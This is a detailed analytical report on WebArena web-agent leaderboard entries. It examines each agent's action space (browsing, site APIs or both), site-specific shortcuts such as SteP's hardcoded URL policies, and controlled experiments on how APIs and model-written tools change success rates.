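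Kapoor and colleagues argue that SteP takes such a shortcut. Its developers hardcoded policies, such as `find_user`, for the specific tasks in WebArena. `find_user` would stop working if the forum changed its URLs, but WebArena can't reveal this weakness because its sites never change. Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent may call policies dozens of times in one task, so even a small chance of failure per call becomes a large one overall. With a 2% chance of failure per call and 20 independent calls, for instance, about a third of tasks would fail.

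The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half is less so. SteP averaged about 10 actions per WebArena task, so dozens of policy calls would be unusual. The failures also wouldn't be independent, since a new URL scheme would break every call to `find_user` at once and leave the GitLab policies unaffected.

WebArena also has no held-out tasks, meaning tasks that developers can't see while they build their agents. According to Kapoor and colleagues, what a benchmark should hold out depends on how general an agent it is supposed to test. For an agent that does one job, varying the conditions is enough, for example by changing a site's layout. For an agent that should handle any task on the web, the benchmark needs unseen tasks, preferably on unseen websites. They place WebArena in this second group but concede that its intended purpose is hard to confirm. WebArena has neither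 kind of held-out set. Of the eight benchmarks in the second group that they surveyed, one had a suitable set.

Kapoor and colleagues expect SteP to do drastically worse on new sites because none of its hardcoded policies would apply, but they didn't test this. There is some support for their prediction in SteP's own paper. Sodhi and colleagues found the largest gains on the forum and the shop, where they note that their policies cover the most templates. They could have tested the prediction more directly by reporting the score on the templates that no policy covers, about 120 by their count.

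Kapoor and colleagues call SteP's leaderboard score misleading for a company that wants a web agent. The company might see SteP at the top and expect it to do about as well on the company's own tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues don't blame Sodhi and colleagues for this. They accept that SteP's design makes sense for its purpose, which was to find out how to combine policies for tasks known in advance. They think benchmark developers are responsible for ruling out shortcuts, since this is much easier than inspecting every agent. Sodhi and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation, writing that anyone who wants to use SteP in a new domain has to identify the common subtasks and write the policies by hand, which takes knowledge of the domain.

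### How much the URLs mattered

The vivid example of `find_user` may give the wrong impression of where SteP's score came from. Sodhi and colleagues report results for a sample of task templates, a few of which are relevant here. They compare SteP with an earlier GPT-4 agent that didn't have their instructions.

Both agents succeeded 20% of the time on the template for listing products in a certain order, which is what the shop's URL patterns are for. The success rate rose from 17% to 50% on the template for liking a particular user's posts, where `find_user` should help. But it rose more on templates for which the published policies contain no URL pattern. It went from 0% to 60% for posting a notice in a suitable forum, and from 0% to 100% for listing customers' complaints about a product. These percentages are rough because each template has only a handful of tasks, but they suggest that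 the agent's score isn't due to URL patterns.

Sodhi and colleagues also tested an agent with the instructions from all the policies in a single prompt of up to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words). It completed 23% of tasks, while the earlier agent completed 15% and SteP 33%. The written advice and the stack both seem to have contributed to SteP's higher score, but the length limit may have cut some advice from the single prompt, and the earlier agent used an older version of GPT-4.

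The fault Kapoor and colleagues identify therefore lies mainly in the task-specific knowledge. An agent that notices `/user/` in an address and reuses the pattern for another name has learned something about the site by using it, and it could do the same on an unfamiliar site. SteP's instruction to use the Filter button involves no URL, but it is as useless on another site as a built-in URL pattern. The rule about delivery addresses is worse because it gives the agent an answer, so the agent doesn't attempt the task.

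One disadvantage of URL patterns is that nothing on the current page shows the model when a site's address scheme has changed and the old pattern no longer works. If the site's designers rename a menu instead, a model reading the page may work out which new item to click. That difference is a reason to record URL patterns separately from other advice in a prompt, but a label covering only direct URL construction would have missed most of what made SteP unusual.

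The hybrid agent's existing API documentation would also be useless on an unseen website, and somebody would have to collect documentation for the new site. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this manual work limits how far the method scales. Until then, the hybrid agent could still browse. SteP could also continue without its policies, with much the same abilities as an ordinary baseline agent.

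### Whether either agent broke a rule

The spreadsheet's requirements don't restrict an agent's actions or forbid advice about the sites, so SteP's URL patterns broke no written rule. SteP departed more obviously from the benchmark by omitting eight tasks, but ASAPP's later run includes them.

The hybrid agent went beyond the original action space. But three of the four people who wrote its paper, including Xu and Zhou, also co-wrote the WebArena paper, so it would be strange to accuse them of breaking their own benchmark's rules. They evidently considered API access a fair way to attempt the tasks, as long as the leaderboard row mentioned it.

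They favor APIs because web pages are designed for people to see and use. That is true whether an agent reads a page as text or as a screenshot. An API gives a program the same information in a form that suits programs.

The hybrid agent cost $1.40 per task, compared with roughly $0.10 for the browsing agent, although both took about the same number of steps on average (8.5 and 8.4). Most of the extra cost comes from the long lists of API endpoints in the prompt. Song and colleagues consider this cost justified by the higher success rate, and expect the cost to fall if an agent can retrieve only the relevant APIs.

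*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft lists among its publications, argues more broadly that agents should stop relying on clicks and keystrokes because these are brittle, inefficient and hard to verify. It proposes "Web Verbs", a shared collection of functions for what websites can do. Each function would declare the types of its input and result. It could also state what must be true before and after it runs, and keep a log. A website could implement a verb with an API or a reliable sequence of browser operations, and the agent would call it the same way in both cases.

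Kapoor and colleagues worry that SteP's hardcoded pattern will break when the site changes, and Jiang and colleagues have the same worry about clicks. SteP's `find_user` is fragile because ASAPP wrote it from outside and the forum's operators don't know it exists. If the operators offered `find_user` themselves and kept it up to date, they could change their URLs without breaking any agent.

Jiang and colleagues argue for how the web should develop. They offer a proof of concept and some case studies, which are not evidence about WebArena scores. Like other custom tools, Web Verbs would hide the route behind the function call, though the logs could record it.

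The opposing argument concerns what WebArena measures. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a keyboard, a mouse and an address bar. Song and colleagues write that researchers normally treat WebArena's tasks as web navigation, and they describe their own agent as having an expanded action space. A reader who takes the success rate as a measure of how well an agent can operate a website will overestimate the hybrid agent, because it earns part of its score by calling APIs instead. Some tasks also have no API, and Song and colleagues give shopping on Amazon as an example.

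The hybrid's score measures how well an agent can do with both the pages and good APIs, which is different from what a browser-only agent's score measures. This difference doesn't make API use illegitimate. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about another site that collects results, argue that its maintainers are responsible for making sure that all results on one leaderboard come from the same evaluation method.

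The 13 forum endpoints are harder to defend, even if one accepts Song and colleagues' case for APIs. Kapoor and colleagues see realism as WebArena's main attraction, and a real user can only use the APIs that a site has. The added endpoints raised the API-only agent's score by about 10 tasks, or 1.2 points on the full benchmark. Song and colleagues don't report what the hybrid agent would have scored without them.

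## What papers and code reveal about the other leading entries

Few of the agents ranked above the hybrid agent and SteP are as easy to examine. Some developers describe an architecture without listing its actions, and others have released code or trajectories with little explanation.

The most important entries here are the top ten in Steel.dev's November 2026 table, along with AgentOccam, which has a reduced action set, and CodeAct, whose name suggests an unusual one. Public sources are enough to classify five of these twelve, all as browser-only. The action spaces of the other seven, including the top two, WebTactix and OpAgent, are "undisclosed" in the sense that neither the WebArena team's spreadsheet nor Steel.dev's table lists them. An agent's own code or trajectories may still show which actions it can take.

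### Fewer actions, more advice

AgentOccam-Judge, at 45.7%, is an Amazon agent with a deliberately small action space. None of the eight actions in WebChoreArena's runs calls an API, so the agent is browser-only. According to Steel.dev, GPT-4 Turbo both runs the agent and acts as the "Judge" of which action it should take. Judging affects the agent's choices but does not add to the actions available.

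Neither result table records whether AgentOccam kept `goto`. This matters because an agent without `goto` or an address bar can't construct URLs. Amazon's published code should show whether AgentOccam kept the action.

ColorBrowserAgent, third in Steel.dev's table at 71.2%, uses an action space adapted from AgentOccam's to reduce execution errors. Wang and colleagues ran it in BrowserGym with a limit of 30 steps. They give clicking, typing, scrolling and stopping as examples of its actions but don't print the full list. Their appendix mentions `goto`, but in a description of WebArena, so it isn't evidence that their own agent had it. They describe no API calls, so the agent appears to be browser-only.

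Wang and colleagues also gave the agent 52 tips about the sites: 18 for the store admin portal, 13 for GitLab, nine for the shop, seven for the map and five for the forum. To write them, people studied the agent's failures in a first round of WebArena tasks, which it attempted without help. This took less than one working day. The team froze the tips before the final evaluation, and nobody helped the agent during it.

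The agent finds relevant tips partly by matching the current page's URL against stored patterns. It uses these patterns only to look up tips, not to construct URLs directly.

Annotators were instructed to describe how a site works, not how to complete one task. Many of the published examples do this, such as one explaining that new members join a GitLab project through the "Invite members" button on its members tab. Others look more like conventions for satisfying WebArena's evaluator. One tip is to put everything in the body of a forum post, including URLs, and leave the URL field empty. Another is to treat an order marked "processing" as out of delivery, though a shopper would not necessarily interpret the status that way.

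The tips are based on failures on tasks from the same pool as the final test. Kapoor and colleagues' criticism of SteP therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because most of the tips could help with anything a user does on the site.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the tips carry over to other tasks. They tested the agent, with no new tips, on WebChoreArena, which has harder tasks on the same sites. It completed 47.4% of the tasks with the existing tips and 34.4% without them. The largest gain was on GitLab, from 33.9% to 53.5%. Because the sites were the same, this doesn't show how the agent would do on unfamiliar ones, and the developers acknowledge that a new site would need more human help at first.

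### IBM's agent and its two kinds of access

CUGA, IBM's Computer Using Generalist Agent, is harder to classify because IBM has used the name for systems with different action spaces. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes the version from February 2025, which scored 61.7% on WebArena. In that version, one component splits a task into subtasks and tracks progress, others plan and carry out the individual steps on a page, and another extracts information. The agent sees screenshots and the accessibility tree (a text outline of the elements on a page) and controls the browser through Playwright.

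An agent that uses Playwright may not be browser-only, because the library can also send requests directly. But everything Marreed and colleagues describe CUGA doing involves pages: choosing from dropdown menus, typing into search boxes and getting around pop-ups. They present this as a first version for tasks within web applications, and their later plans include testing it on benchmarks that combine desktop applications, coding and APIs.

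By October 2025, CUGA had API access as well. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved et al., 2025) describes one component that operates a browser and another that selects APIs and writes code to call them. The paper reports 61.7% on WebArena alongside this newer design. IBM Research's *Introducing CUGA* also advertises both kinds of access and, a few paragraphs later, second place on WebArena. A reader who started with either source could reasonably assume that CUGA had used site APIs to achieve its WebArena results.

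The later paper almost certainly repeats the February result, because it has the same overall score and the same results for GitLab, the forum, the shop, the admin portal and the tasks that span several sites. IBM does not explicitly say that API access was off, so "browser-only" is a strong inference.

In a recruitment pilot, IBM turned off CUGA's browser component for governance reasons and connected the agent to 13 read-only APIs. The same name therefore covers a system that apparently used only a browser and one that used only APIs. The software IBM has since released also has a hybrid mode, which users turn on in a settings file.

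Shlomov and colleagues list the browser component's actions as click, type, select and navigate. They don't define "navigate", which could mean opening any URL or only moving between pages the agent has already found.

CUGA also explores the menus and pages of each new application and builds something like a site map. It then gives its planners the parts that seem relevant to the task. Marreed and colleagues added this after finding that the planners misread vague requests because they didn't know what the application could do. The paper doesn't specify what the map contains, but if it includes addresses, the agent could jump straight to pages deep within a site. Because CUGA builds the map itself, it can at least do the same on another site, which SteP can't do with its handwritten policies.

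The developers themselves also learned from the benchmark. They began with 22 tasks, of which the first version completed 15%, and studied the failures before enlarging the sample to 44, 90, 190 and finally all 812 tasks. The sample of 190 was meant to cover every template. (Zhou and colleagues count 241 templates, so the two groups must count them differently.) Most of the changes Marreed and colleagues describe are general, such as better handling of pop-ups, but the team had seen tasks of every type before the final run.

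IBM published a dashboard with the result and trajectory for each task, so readers can check the classification. For the question about the best-selling product of 2022, for instance, the dashboard lists a pass in six steps. The trajectory viewer shows the agent's instruction, the element it acted on and the current URL, so a reader could see a jump to an address that no earlier page had contained.

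### Did Claude Code have a shell?

Claude Code with GBOX MCP scored 68.0%, the highest result in the team's spreadsheet. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and ordinarily has access to a shell, where it can run commands. That access would be enough to call a site's API. For example, a single `curl` command, which sends a web request, could fetch a list of commits from GitLab without opening a page.

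The agent can also act through the GBOX tools. Steel.dev examined the published report and an execution log from October 25, 2025, and identified the backbone model as Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also found that Claude describes its target in words and a separate model hosted by GBOX locates that target on a screenshot, so the agent could operate pages visually. Steel.dev was investigating which models the system used, and its notes don't cover whether a shell or any other program for sending requests was available.

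The product's documentation is unclear on this too. In the README of the *GBOX* code repository, babelcloud advertises a Linux desktop where agents can use a browser, a terminal and a code editor. But according to a note in the May 2026 version, the MCP server supports only Android devices, and it is named `gbox-android` in the sample configuration. WebArena's sites are ordinary websites, so the October 2025 run presumably used a different version of the server or a browser on an Android device. babelcloud doesn't mention WebArena in the README.

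Shell access during the runs is therefore undisclosed. Complete trajectories would show whether the agent ever used a shell, and GBOX's configuration of Claude Code would show whether it could have. If the agent had a shell but never used it, its score is still a browsing score, even though its action space was larger than WebArena's.

Removing Claude Code's own shell might not make the agent browser-only. If it controlled a full desktop with a terminal, it could click the terminal window and type the same `curl` command with simulated keystrokes. An agent that acts only through a graphical interface is browser-only if the browser is the only program it can reach.

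### Descriptions without an action list

Steel.dev notes that Kimi K2.5 browsed through the graphical interface without external tools. This note, which comes from Moonshot AI's technical report, is the clearest statement about tools for any agent in the top ten. Steel.dev also distinguishes this result from Agent Swarm, Moonshot's system for coordinating agents. If the description is accurate, Kimi used no site APIs or custom tools, so it can count as browser-only. It could still have constructed URLs directly, because a browser's address bar is part of its graphical interface.

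For WebTactix and OpAgent, Steel.dev describes the models in detail but not the actions the agents can take. WebTactix uses DeepSeek-V3.2 in several roles, including planning and extracting information, and searches through a tree of possible steps. That description doesn't show whether those steps can include requests to GitLab's API. WebTactix would keep first place even if its 13 omitted tasks were counted as failures.

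OpAgent, from CodeFuse AI, uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, check and summarize its work, and a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-VL for grounding, or locating the page elements it acts on. The grounding model suggests that OpAgent clicks on pages, but it could have other actions too. CodeFuse AI has published the code and final trajectories, so the full action space may well be public. Running the released OpAgent-32B model would be a poor way to check, because Steel.dev found that it belongs to a later, single-model version, and the 71.6% score came from the earlier combination of models.

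OpenAI's Operator, at 58.1%, has a similar problem with versions. Steel.dev traces the score to the original Computer-Using Agent of January 2025, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. It warns against confusing that model with the later o3-based Operator or the version OpenAI offered to developers in March 2025. Documentation for the later models may not describe the actions available in the WebArena run.

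The term "computer use" doesn't narrow down the action space much, because Shlomov and colleagues apply it to commercial systems that may control a desktop or a browser and may work with files. The spreadsheet lists no actions but refers readers to OpenAI's system card, a document about the model and its safety. Operator probably worked through the screen, given its reliance on vision, but the tables don't establish that this was its only route.

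### CodeAct without the code

CodeAct wasn't acting through code when it scored 2.3%, so this result isn't evidence that an unusual action space can fail to raise an agent's score.

The CodeAct result matches one in *Synatra*, a paper about a different web agent. Ou, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter CodeActAgent as a baseline, and it completed 2.34% of WebArena's tasks. They used WebArena's original action space and list its 12 actions, including `goto(URL)`, in an appendix. They also prompted the baseline models to respond in ordinary language instead of programs. The CodeAct row is therefore browser-only, and its action space is the best documented of the twelve rows.

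CodeActAgent was at a disadvantage in this test. Its training format uses regular expressions (text search patterns) to identify page elements and requires carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Ou and colleagues consider this workable on simple pages with a few elements but not on pages as complex as WebArena's. They gave all the models the same general instructions, without examples, and found that CodeActAgent and similar models did much worse. The score reflects a small model working outside its usual format, so it doesn't show how much code would have helped or hurt.

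Ou and colleagues' own model, Synatra, writes its actions in Python, for example `click(element_id="9945")`. These are the usual clicks and keystrokes in a different notation, and Synatra can't do anything in the browser that the other baselines couldn't. An agent that writes code may thus have the same action space as one that doesn't. The notation still seems to have helped. When the researchers trained two versions on the same 30,000 examples, the one that wrote programs did better on WebArena than the one that used ordinary language.

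Song and colleagues' API-only agent is a better example of how an unusual action space doesn't guarantee a high score, because it did poorly on the forum tasks.

The *Synatra* paper also reports scores for two Llama 3 models and the smaller CodeLlama, which are near the bottom of the leaderboard. These scores match those in the spreadsheet, which credits them to the WebArena team. Zhou and Xu are authors of both the *Synatra* and *WebArena* papers. The models presumably had the same 12 actions, and their scores of between 0% and 7% are unlikely to mislead anyone about the state of the art.

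### Three companies with little on record

Narada AI's agent scored 64.2%. According to Steel.dev, the company's blog post links its proprietary system to research on a method called Plan-and-Act but doesn't identify the models behind the result. Steel.dev declined to assume that the commercial agent used the same models as the research, and the same caution should apply to its action space. The spreadsheet links to trajectories for this entry, which could show the actions the agent took, but neither table lists the actions available to it.

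Jace.AI's entry, a system called AWA-1.5, scored 57.1%. Steel.dev mentions proprietary processing of the DOM, the browser's internal representation of a page, which tells us about what the agent reads but not which actions it can take. Jace.AI submitted trajectories as action descriptions with screenshots. These could show whether the agent ever left the browser, if the descriptions are literal enough. A phrase like "opened the order history" wouldn't show whether the agent clicked a link or entered an address.

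DeepSky has the least documentation of the three and the highest score, 66.9%. Steel.dev found no paper, code or other public source for it beyond the spreadsheet, and the row's trajectory link mistakenly points to GBOX's files.

### How many entries fit a category

The table below lists the twelve entries by score. "Unclear" in the actions column means a source describes the agent's actions but omits the detail in question.

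| Entry | Score | Actions documented | Site-specific knowledge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | 74.3% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Steel.dev's notes; code is public |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | Undisclosed, apart from a model that locates page elements | Undisclosed | Steel.dev's notes; code and trajectories are public |
| ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | Browser-only: click, type, scroll, stop; `goto` unclear | 52 tips written by people | Good: Wang and colleagues' paper, but no full list |
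| Claude Code + GBOX MCP | 68.0% | Visual control of pages; shell access undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial: Steel.dev's notes on the logs |
| DeepSky | 66.9% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Score only |
| Narada AI | 64.2% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Company's blog post; trajectories linked |
| IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Probably browser-only: click, type, select, navigate; arbitrary URLs unclear | Site map that the agent builds | Good: two papers and a public dashboard |
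| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | Browser-only: graphical interface, no external tools; URL entry unclear | Undisclosed | Second-hand: Steel.dev's summary of the technical report |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Steel.dev's notes on the model |
| Jace.AI | 57.1% | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Action descriptions and screenshots |
| AgentOccam-Judge | 45.7% | Browser-only: eight actions; `goto` undisclosed | Undisclosed | Good: WebChoreArena's runs; code is public |
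| CodeAct | 2.3% | Browser-only: WebArena's 12 actions, including `goto` | None in the prompt | Strong: full list in Ou and colleagues' paper |

Of the five classifications, those of ColorBrowserAgent, AgentOccam and CodeAct rest on fairly direct descriptions of the actions. CUGA's is inferred from two papers, and Kimi's depends on a second-hand summary. Of the twelve entries, only CodeAct has a printed list that includes `goto`. The evidence is therefore much more useful for ruling out API use than for showing which agents could construct URLs.

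Including the hybrid agent and SteP, seven of the 14 entries are now classified. Six are browser-only and one is a hybrid, so the tables ranked agents with different action spaces together. The team's spreadsheet noted API use for the only agent confirmed to have used site APIs on WebArena, so it has no confirmed case of unlabeled API use. Steel.dev's table dropped that note for a time.

The stronger claim, that the spreadsheet included several such agents without labeling them, is unproven. It could still be true, because the top three entries, GBOX, DeepSky and Narada, can't be classified. GBOX is the one to check first, since its agent normally comes with a shell and its logs are public.

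Unmarked differences in site knowledge are easier to demonstrate. The spreadsheet includes a note that people wrote SteP's plans, but CUGA's row has no remark about its site maps. Steel.dev mentions ColorBrowserAgent's site knowledge only in passing, while working out which models the agent used. When Wang and colleagues removed the component that supplies this knowledge as tips, the agent's success rate on a 165-task subset of WebArena fell from 72.6% to 65.4%. That 7.2-point drop is larger than the 6.3-point gap between first and fourth place in Steel.dev's table.

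## Controlled comparisons of action spaces

Ranking agents with different action spaces together matters only if the action space changes their scores. The best test is to run the same backbone model on the same tasks with different sets of actions. In experiments close to this by several research groups, access to site APIs raised WebArena scores by 12 to 24 points, while tools written by language models had small and inconsistent effects. None of these experiments isolated the effect of direct URL construction.

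### Browsing, APIs or both

In 2024, Song and colleagues compared three agents, all running on GPT-4o. One could only browse, one could only write code and call APIs, and the third, a hybrid, could do both. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

| Site | Browsing | API-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
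| Shop | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Store admin portal | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| More than one site | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

Song and colleagues attribute the differences between sites mainly to the quality of the APIs. The API-only agent did far better than the browsing agent on GitLab and the map, whose APIs they rated best. They examined 100 of the API-only agent's tasks and found that half couldn't be solved with the available APIs. The agent completed 33 of the other 50, made mistakes in its API calls on 11, and misunderstood six.

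The hybrid agent, which adds a browser, completed about 80 more tasks than the API-only agent, and 73 of those were on the store admin portal and the forum. It completed only about one more task on each of GitLab, the map and the shop.

On the admin portal, the hybrid agent's score is close to the sum of the browsing and API agents' scores. Those two agents apparently solved mostly different tasks, which makes sense because the site's API covers products but not their reviews.

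The forum result is odder because the hybrid agent completed 55 tasks, while the browsing agent completed 11 and the API-only agent 20. The hybrid must therefore have solved at least 24 tasks that neither of the others did. Some tasks may need both routes. However, the project page gives a lower figure for the forum, 28.3% or 30 tasks, which is about what one would expect from adding the other two agents' totals. Using that figure reduces the hybrid's advantage over browsing on the whole benchmark from 24 points to 21.

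Song and colleagues used the same backbone model for every agent but different scaffolds. Their browsing agent is OpenHands' existing one, while the API-only and hybrid agents build on its coding agent and have their own instructions and examples. Those two agents could also run Python, which is useful for counting commits or sorting a list however the agent gets the data. They didn't test an agent with Python but no APIs, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the APIs.

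### How model-written tools work

Lou and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in 2026, switching tools on and off within the same scaffold. They tested three scaffolds: Song and colleagues' hybrid agent, SkillWeaver and WALT. The five backbone models were Mistral Large 3.1, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and three sizes of GPT-5 (the full model, mini and nano). SkillWeaver's tools are designed for one site at a time, so Lou and colleagues left out WebArena's 48 multi-site tasks.

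The hybrid agent's tools are the site APIs from Song and colleagues' documentation, which average 437 endpoints per site. Language models wrote the tools for SkillWeaver and WALT, and those tools operate the browser.

*SkillWeaver* describes a system that builds tools by practicing on websites. A model looks at a site and proposes a small skill, such as opening a user's profile. An agent attempts it, and a model judges from the actions and screenshots whether the attempt worked. The system turns the steps of a successful attempt into a Python function, tests it and repairs any faults. With 160 rounds of exploration per site, the system produces an average of 88 tools per site.

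Lou and colleagues call these functions "APIs", which could easily mislead someone classifying the agent. The functions contain Playwright code for operating a browser, so this report counts them as custom tools. One example in the paper uses direct URL construction to open `/admin/catalog/product/` and copies the table of products, including prices and quantities. Another clicks through the menus to create an invoice and a shipment for an order.

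WALT, from Salesforce, has only about eight tools per site. According to *WALT*, an agent explores the site and lists functions that its designers built in, such as searching, sorting and posting comments. The agent demonstrates each function, and a second agent turns the recording into a script in two passes:

1. The first pass reproduces the recorded steps. These can open pages, operate buttons and text boxes, or extract information. For parts of a page that are too unpredictable for fixed instructions, the script can hand a short task to a language model.
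2. The second pass looks for a URL that does the same job. Searches, filters and sorting often put their settings in the address, so WALT can replace a series of clicks with a single change to the URL.

One of the resulting tools sorts search results. It takes the current URL, replaces the values of `sOrder` and `iOrderType`, and opens the new address. The agent only has to choose from a list of options, such as price or publication date.

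WALT's goal in building a tool is to minimize

FailRate + StepCount + AgenticRatio,

where FailRate is the share of test cases that fail, StepCount is the number of basic operations, and AgenticRatio is the share of steps that need a language model. A URL that works usually lowers the last two terms, so the system favors direct URL construction wherever a site allows it. A test agent then tries the finished tool. If the shortcut returns the wrong results, WALT can go back to using the page.

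This automatic approach still has some of the fragility that Kapoor and colleagues criticized in SteP. Lou and colleagues had to correct hard-coded URLs in WALT's tools before they could reproduce its results.

### Site APIs helped every model

The table gives Lou and colleagues' WebArena success rates, first without tools and then with them.

| Backbone model | Hybrid agent | SkillWeaver | WALT |
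|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |

Site APIs raised the hybrid agent's score by 12.4 points (GPT-5-nano) to 19.6 points (GPT-5-mini). These gains are averages that weight the five sites equally, although the shop has nearly twice as many tasks as the forum. Weighting by the number of tasks would lower GPT-5's gain from 13.4 points to about 12.5, because APIs helped least on the shop.

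The gain was largest on the forum for four of the five models, and Grok's gains on the forum and GitLab were equal. This is surprising if gains depend on API quality, since Song and colleagues rated the forum's API the worst of the five. But Song's team had written 13 of its 31 endpoints. Lou and colleagues used the released documentation and didn't test those endpoints separately, so some of the gain may come from functions that the site never offered.

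The gains also depend on the type of task. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark whose tasks involve images, the same APIs added only 3.4 to 8.2 points. Song and colleagues had avoided that benchmark because the sites' APIs offered little support for images.

Model-written tools were much less reliable. WALT's tools lowered GPT-5's score by 2 points and raised Mistral's by 4.9. SkillWeaver's tools changed scores by −2.4 to +2.1 points. Lou and colleagues conclude that such tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them.

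They checked this by having different models write the tools, testing each scaffold on one site. Tools written by GPT-5 raised GPT-5-nano's score from 9.9% to 17.6% on the admin portal with SkillWeaver, and from 17.5% to 29.8% on the forum with WALT. GPT-5 itself gained about one point in each case.

*SkillWeaver*'s own results don't fully fit this rule. GPT-4o rose from 22.6% to 29.8% with tools derived from its own attempts rather than a stronger model's. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. Practice on a site may therefore help a model as strong as the one that practiced, but in Lou and colleagues' tests this benefit had mostly disappeared for newer models.

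*WALT* reports a WebArena score of 50.1%, with GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini operating the browser. Lou and colleagues' run without tools scored higher, though it used GPT-5 in both roles. WALT's tools seem to have contributed little to its score. *WALT* itself compares results with and without tools on all three VisualWebArena sites. On the classified-ads site, for example, tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut its steps by 27%.

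The agents also didn't always use their tools. WALT called none of its tools on 45% of tasks, compared with 21% for SkillWeaver and 11% for the hybrid agent. Tools increased token use in all three scaffolds, and only WALT needed fewer steps with them. The hybrid agent spent extra steps searching its long list of APIs.

Lou and colleagues also turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the original tools or no tools, while GPT-5-nano did better with the executable functions. Knowledge about a site can therefore raise a strong model's score without any change to the action space, much as people's tips did for ColorBrowserAgent.

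### Scaffolds mattered as much as APIs

With GPT-5 and no tools, the three scaffolds scored 36.5%, 39.2% and 52.9%. All three operated a browser, yet their scores differed by up to 16.4 points. The site APIs added 13.4 points to the hybrid agent's score.

An action-space label is not enough to explain a gap between two leaderboard entries. The hybrid agent scores 49.9% with APIs, 3 points below the 52.9% that WALT scores without tools. APIs added 13.4 points to the hybrid agent's score, but without them it was 16.4 points behind WALT. A reader who saw only the two final scores, labeled "hybrid" and "browser-only", might wrongly conclude that APIs are of no use.

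Lou and colleagues' breakdowns of tool use add up to 764 tasks for the hybrid agent and 788 for WALT, so the task sets seem to differ slightly. The 24 extra tasks are about 3% of WALT's total, too few to produce a gap of this size.

Some of the gap comes from what each agent observes. The hybrid agent receives a long text description of the page, made by joining two overlapping versions of the page's structure and truncating the result. WALT and SkillWeaver receive one simplified version and a screenshot. When Lou and colleagues gave screenshots to the hybrid agent without tools, GPT-5's score rose from 39.6% to 46.7% on the admin portal and from 38.7% to 42.5% on the forum.

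The APIs also helped less when the agent had screenshots. On the admin portal, they added 10.9 points without screenshots and 6 points with screenshots. On the forum, the gain fell from 18.8 to 16 points. One would expect this if APIs partly make up for poor browsing. Lou and colleagues didn't give the site APIs to WALT's browsing agent, the strongest of the three scaffolds, so their results don't show how much it would gain from the APIs.

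The choice of backbone model made a larger difference than either. Without tools, WALT scored 24.4% with GPT-5-nano and 52.9% with GPT-5.

### What happened when AgentOccam lost actions

*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changed a WebArena baseline agent running GPT-4 Turbo in stages, partly by shrinking its action space. Each stage in the table includes the changes above it.

| Stage | Change | Success rate |
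|---|---|---|
| Baseline | WebArena's 12 original actions | 16.5% |
| Fewer actions | No `goto`, hovering, key combinations, tab operations, going forward or doing nothing; new actions for taking notes, stopping and going to the homepage | 25.9% |
| No scrolling | The agent receives the whole page at once | 31.7% |
| Simpler pages | Less repeated text and formatting | 37.1% |
| Selected history | The agent also receives relevant parts of earlier pages | 38.2% |
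| Planning | New actions for starting and abandoning plans; less history from old plans | 43.1% |

Yang and colleagues removed `goto` from AgentOccam because the model was bad at remembering which URL led to which content. The result tables alone do not show whether AgentOccam kept the action.

The baseline had used `goto` 511 times, about one action in eight. Removing it, together with the other changes in that stage, raised the score by 9.4 points. The largest gain was on GitLab, from 10.0% to 24.4%, even though GitLab's URLs are unusually convenient for an agent that can construct them. The score fell only on tasks that span several sites, where the agent completed two fewer.

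Yang and colleagues removed several other actions in the same stage as `goto` and added three new ones, so the 9.4-point gain can't be attributed to removing `goto` alone. They also repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 190 tasks, and the results suggest that most of the gain came from something other than removing `goto`.

The Gemini baseline used `goto` only nine times, compared with 115 for GPT-4 Turbo on the same tasks, yet both models improved by 11.6 points with the new, smaller action set. The Gemini baseline took about one action per task (not counting the one that ends it), while Gemini with the smaller set took about 11. The baseline was apparently stopping almost immediately, and much of the improvement probably came from working on the tasks for longer.

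The later stages also mix different kinds of change. Removing scrolling gave the agent more of the page to read, and the planning actions changed which parts of its history it could see. The full sequence is good evidence that interface design matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the effect of each action separately.

Yang and colleagues also combined AgentOccam with SteP's written policies. The combined agent used `goto` 132 times and scored 41.1%, 2 points lower than AgentOccam alone. SteP has URL patterns for only two sites, the shop and the forum. Adding its policies raised AgentOccam's score from 40.6% to 46.5% on the shop but lowered it from 61.3% to 50.9% on the forum.

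This is the closest test of SteP's URL patterns, but the policies also contain much other advice. On the shopping site, for example, an instruction not to submit an email that the agent had only been asked to draft helped. On the forum site, an instruction to look at the alphabetical list led the agent away from a suitable forum it had already found.

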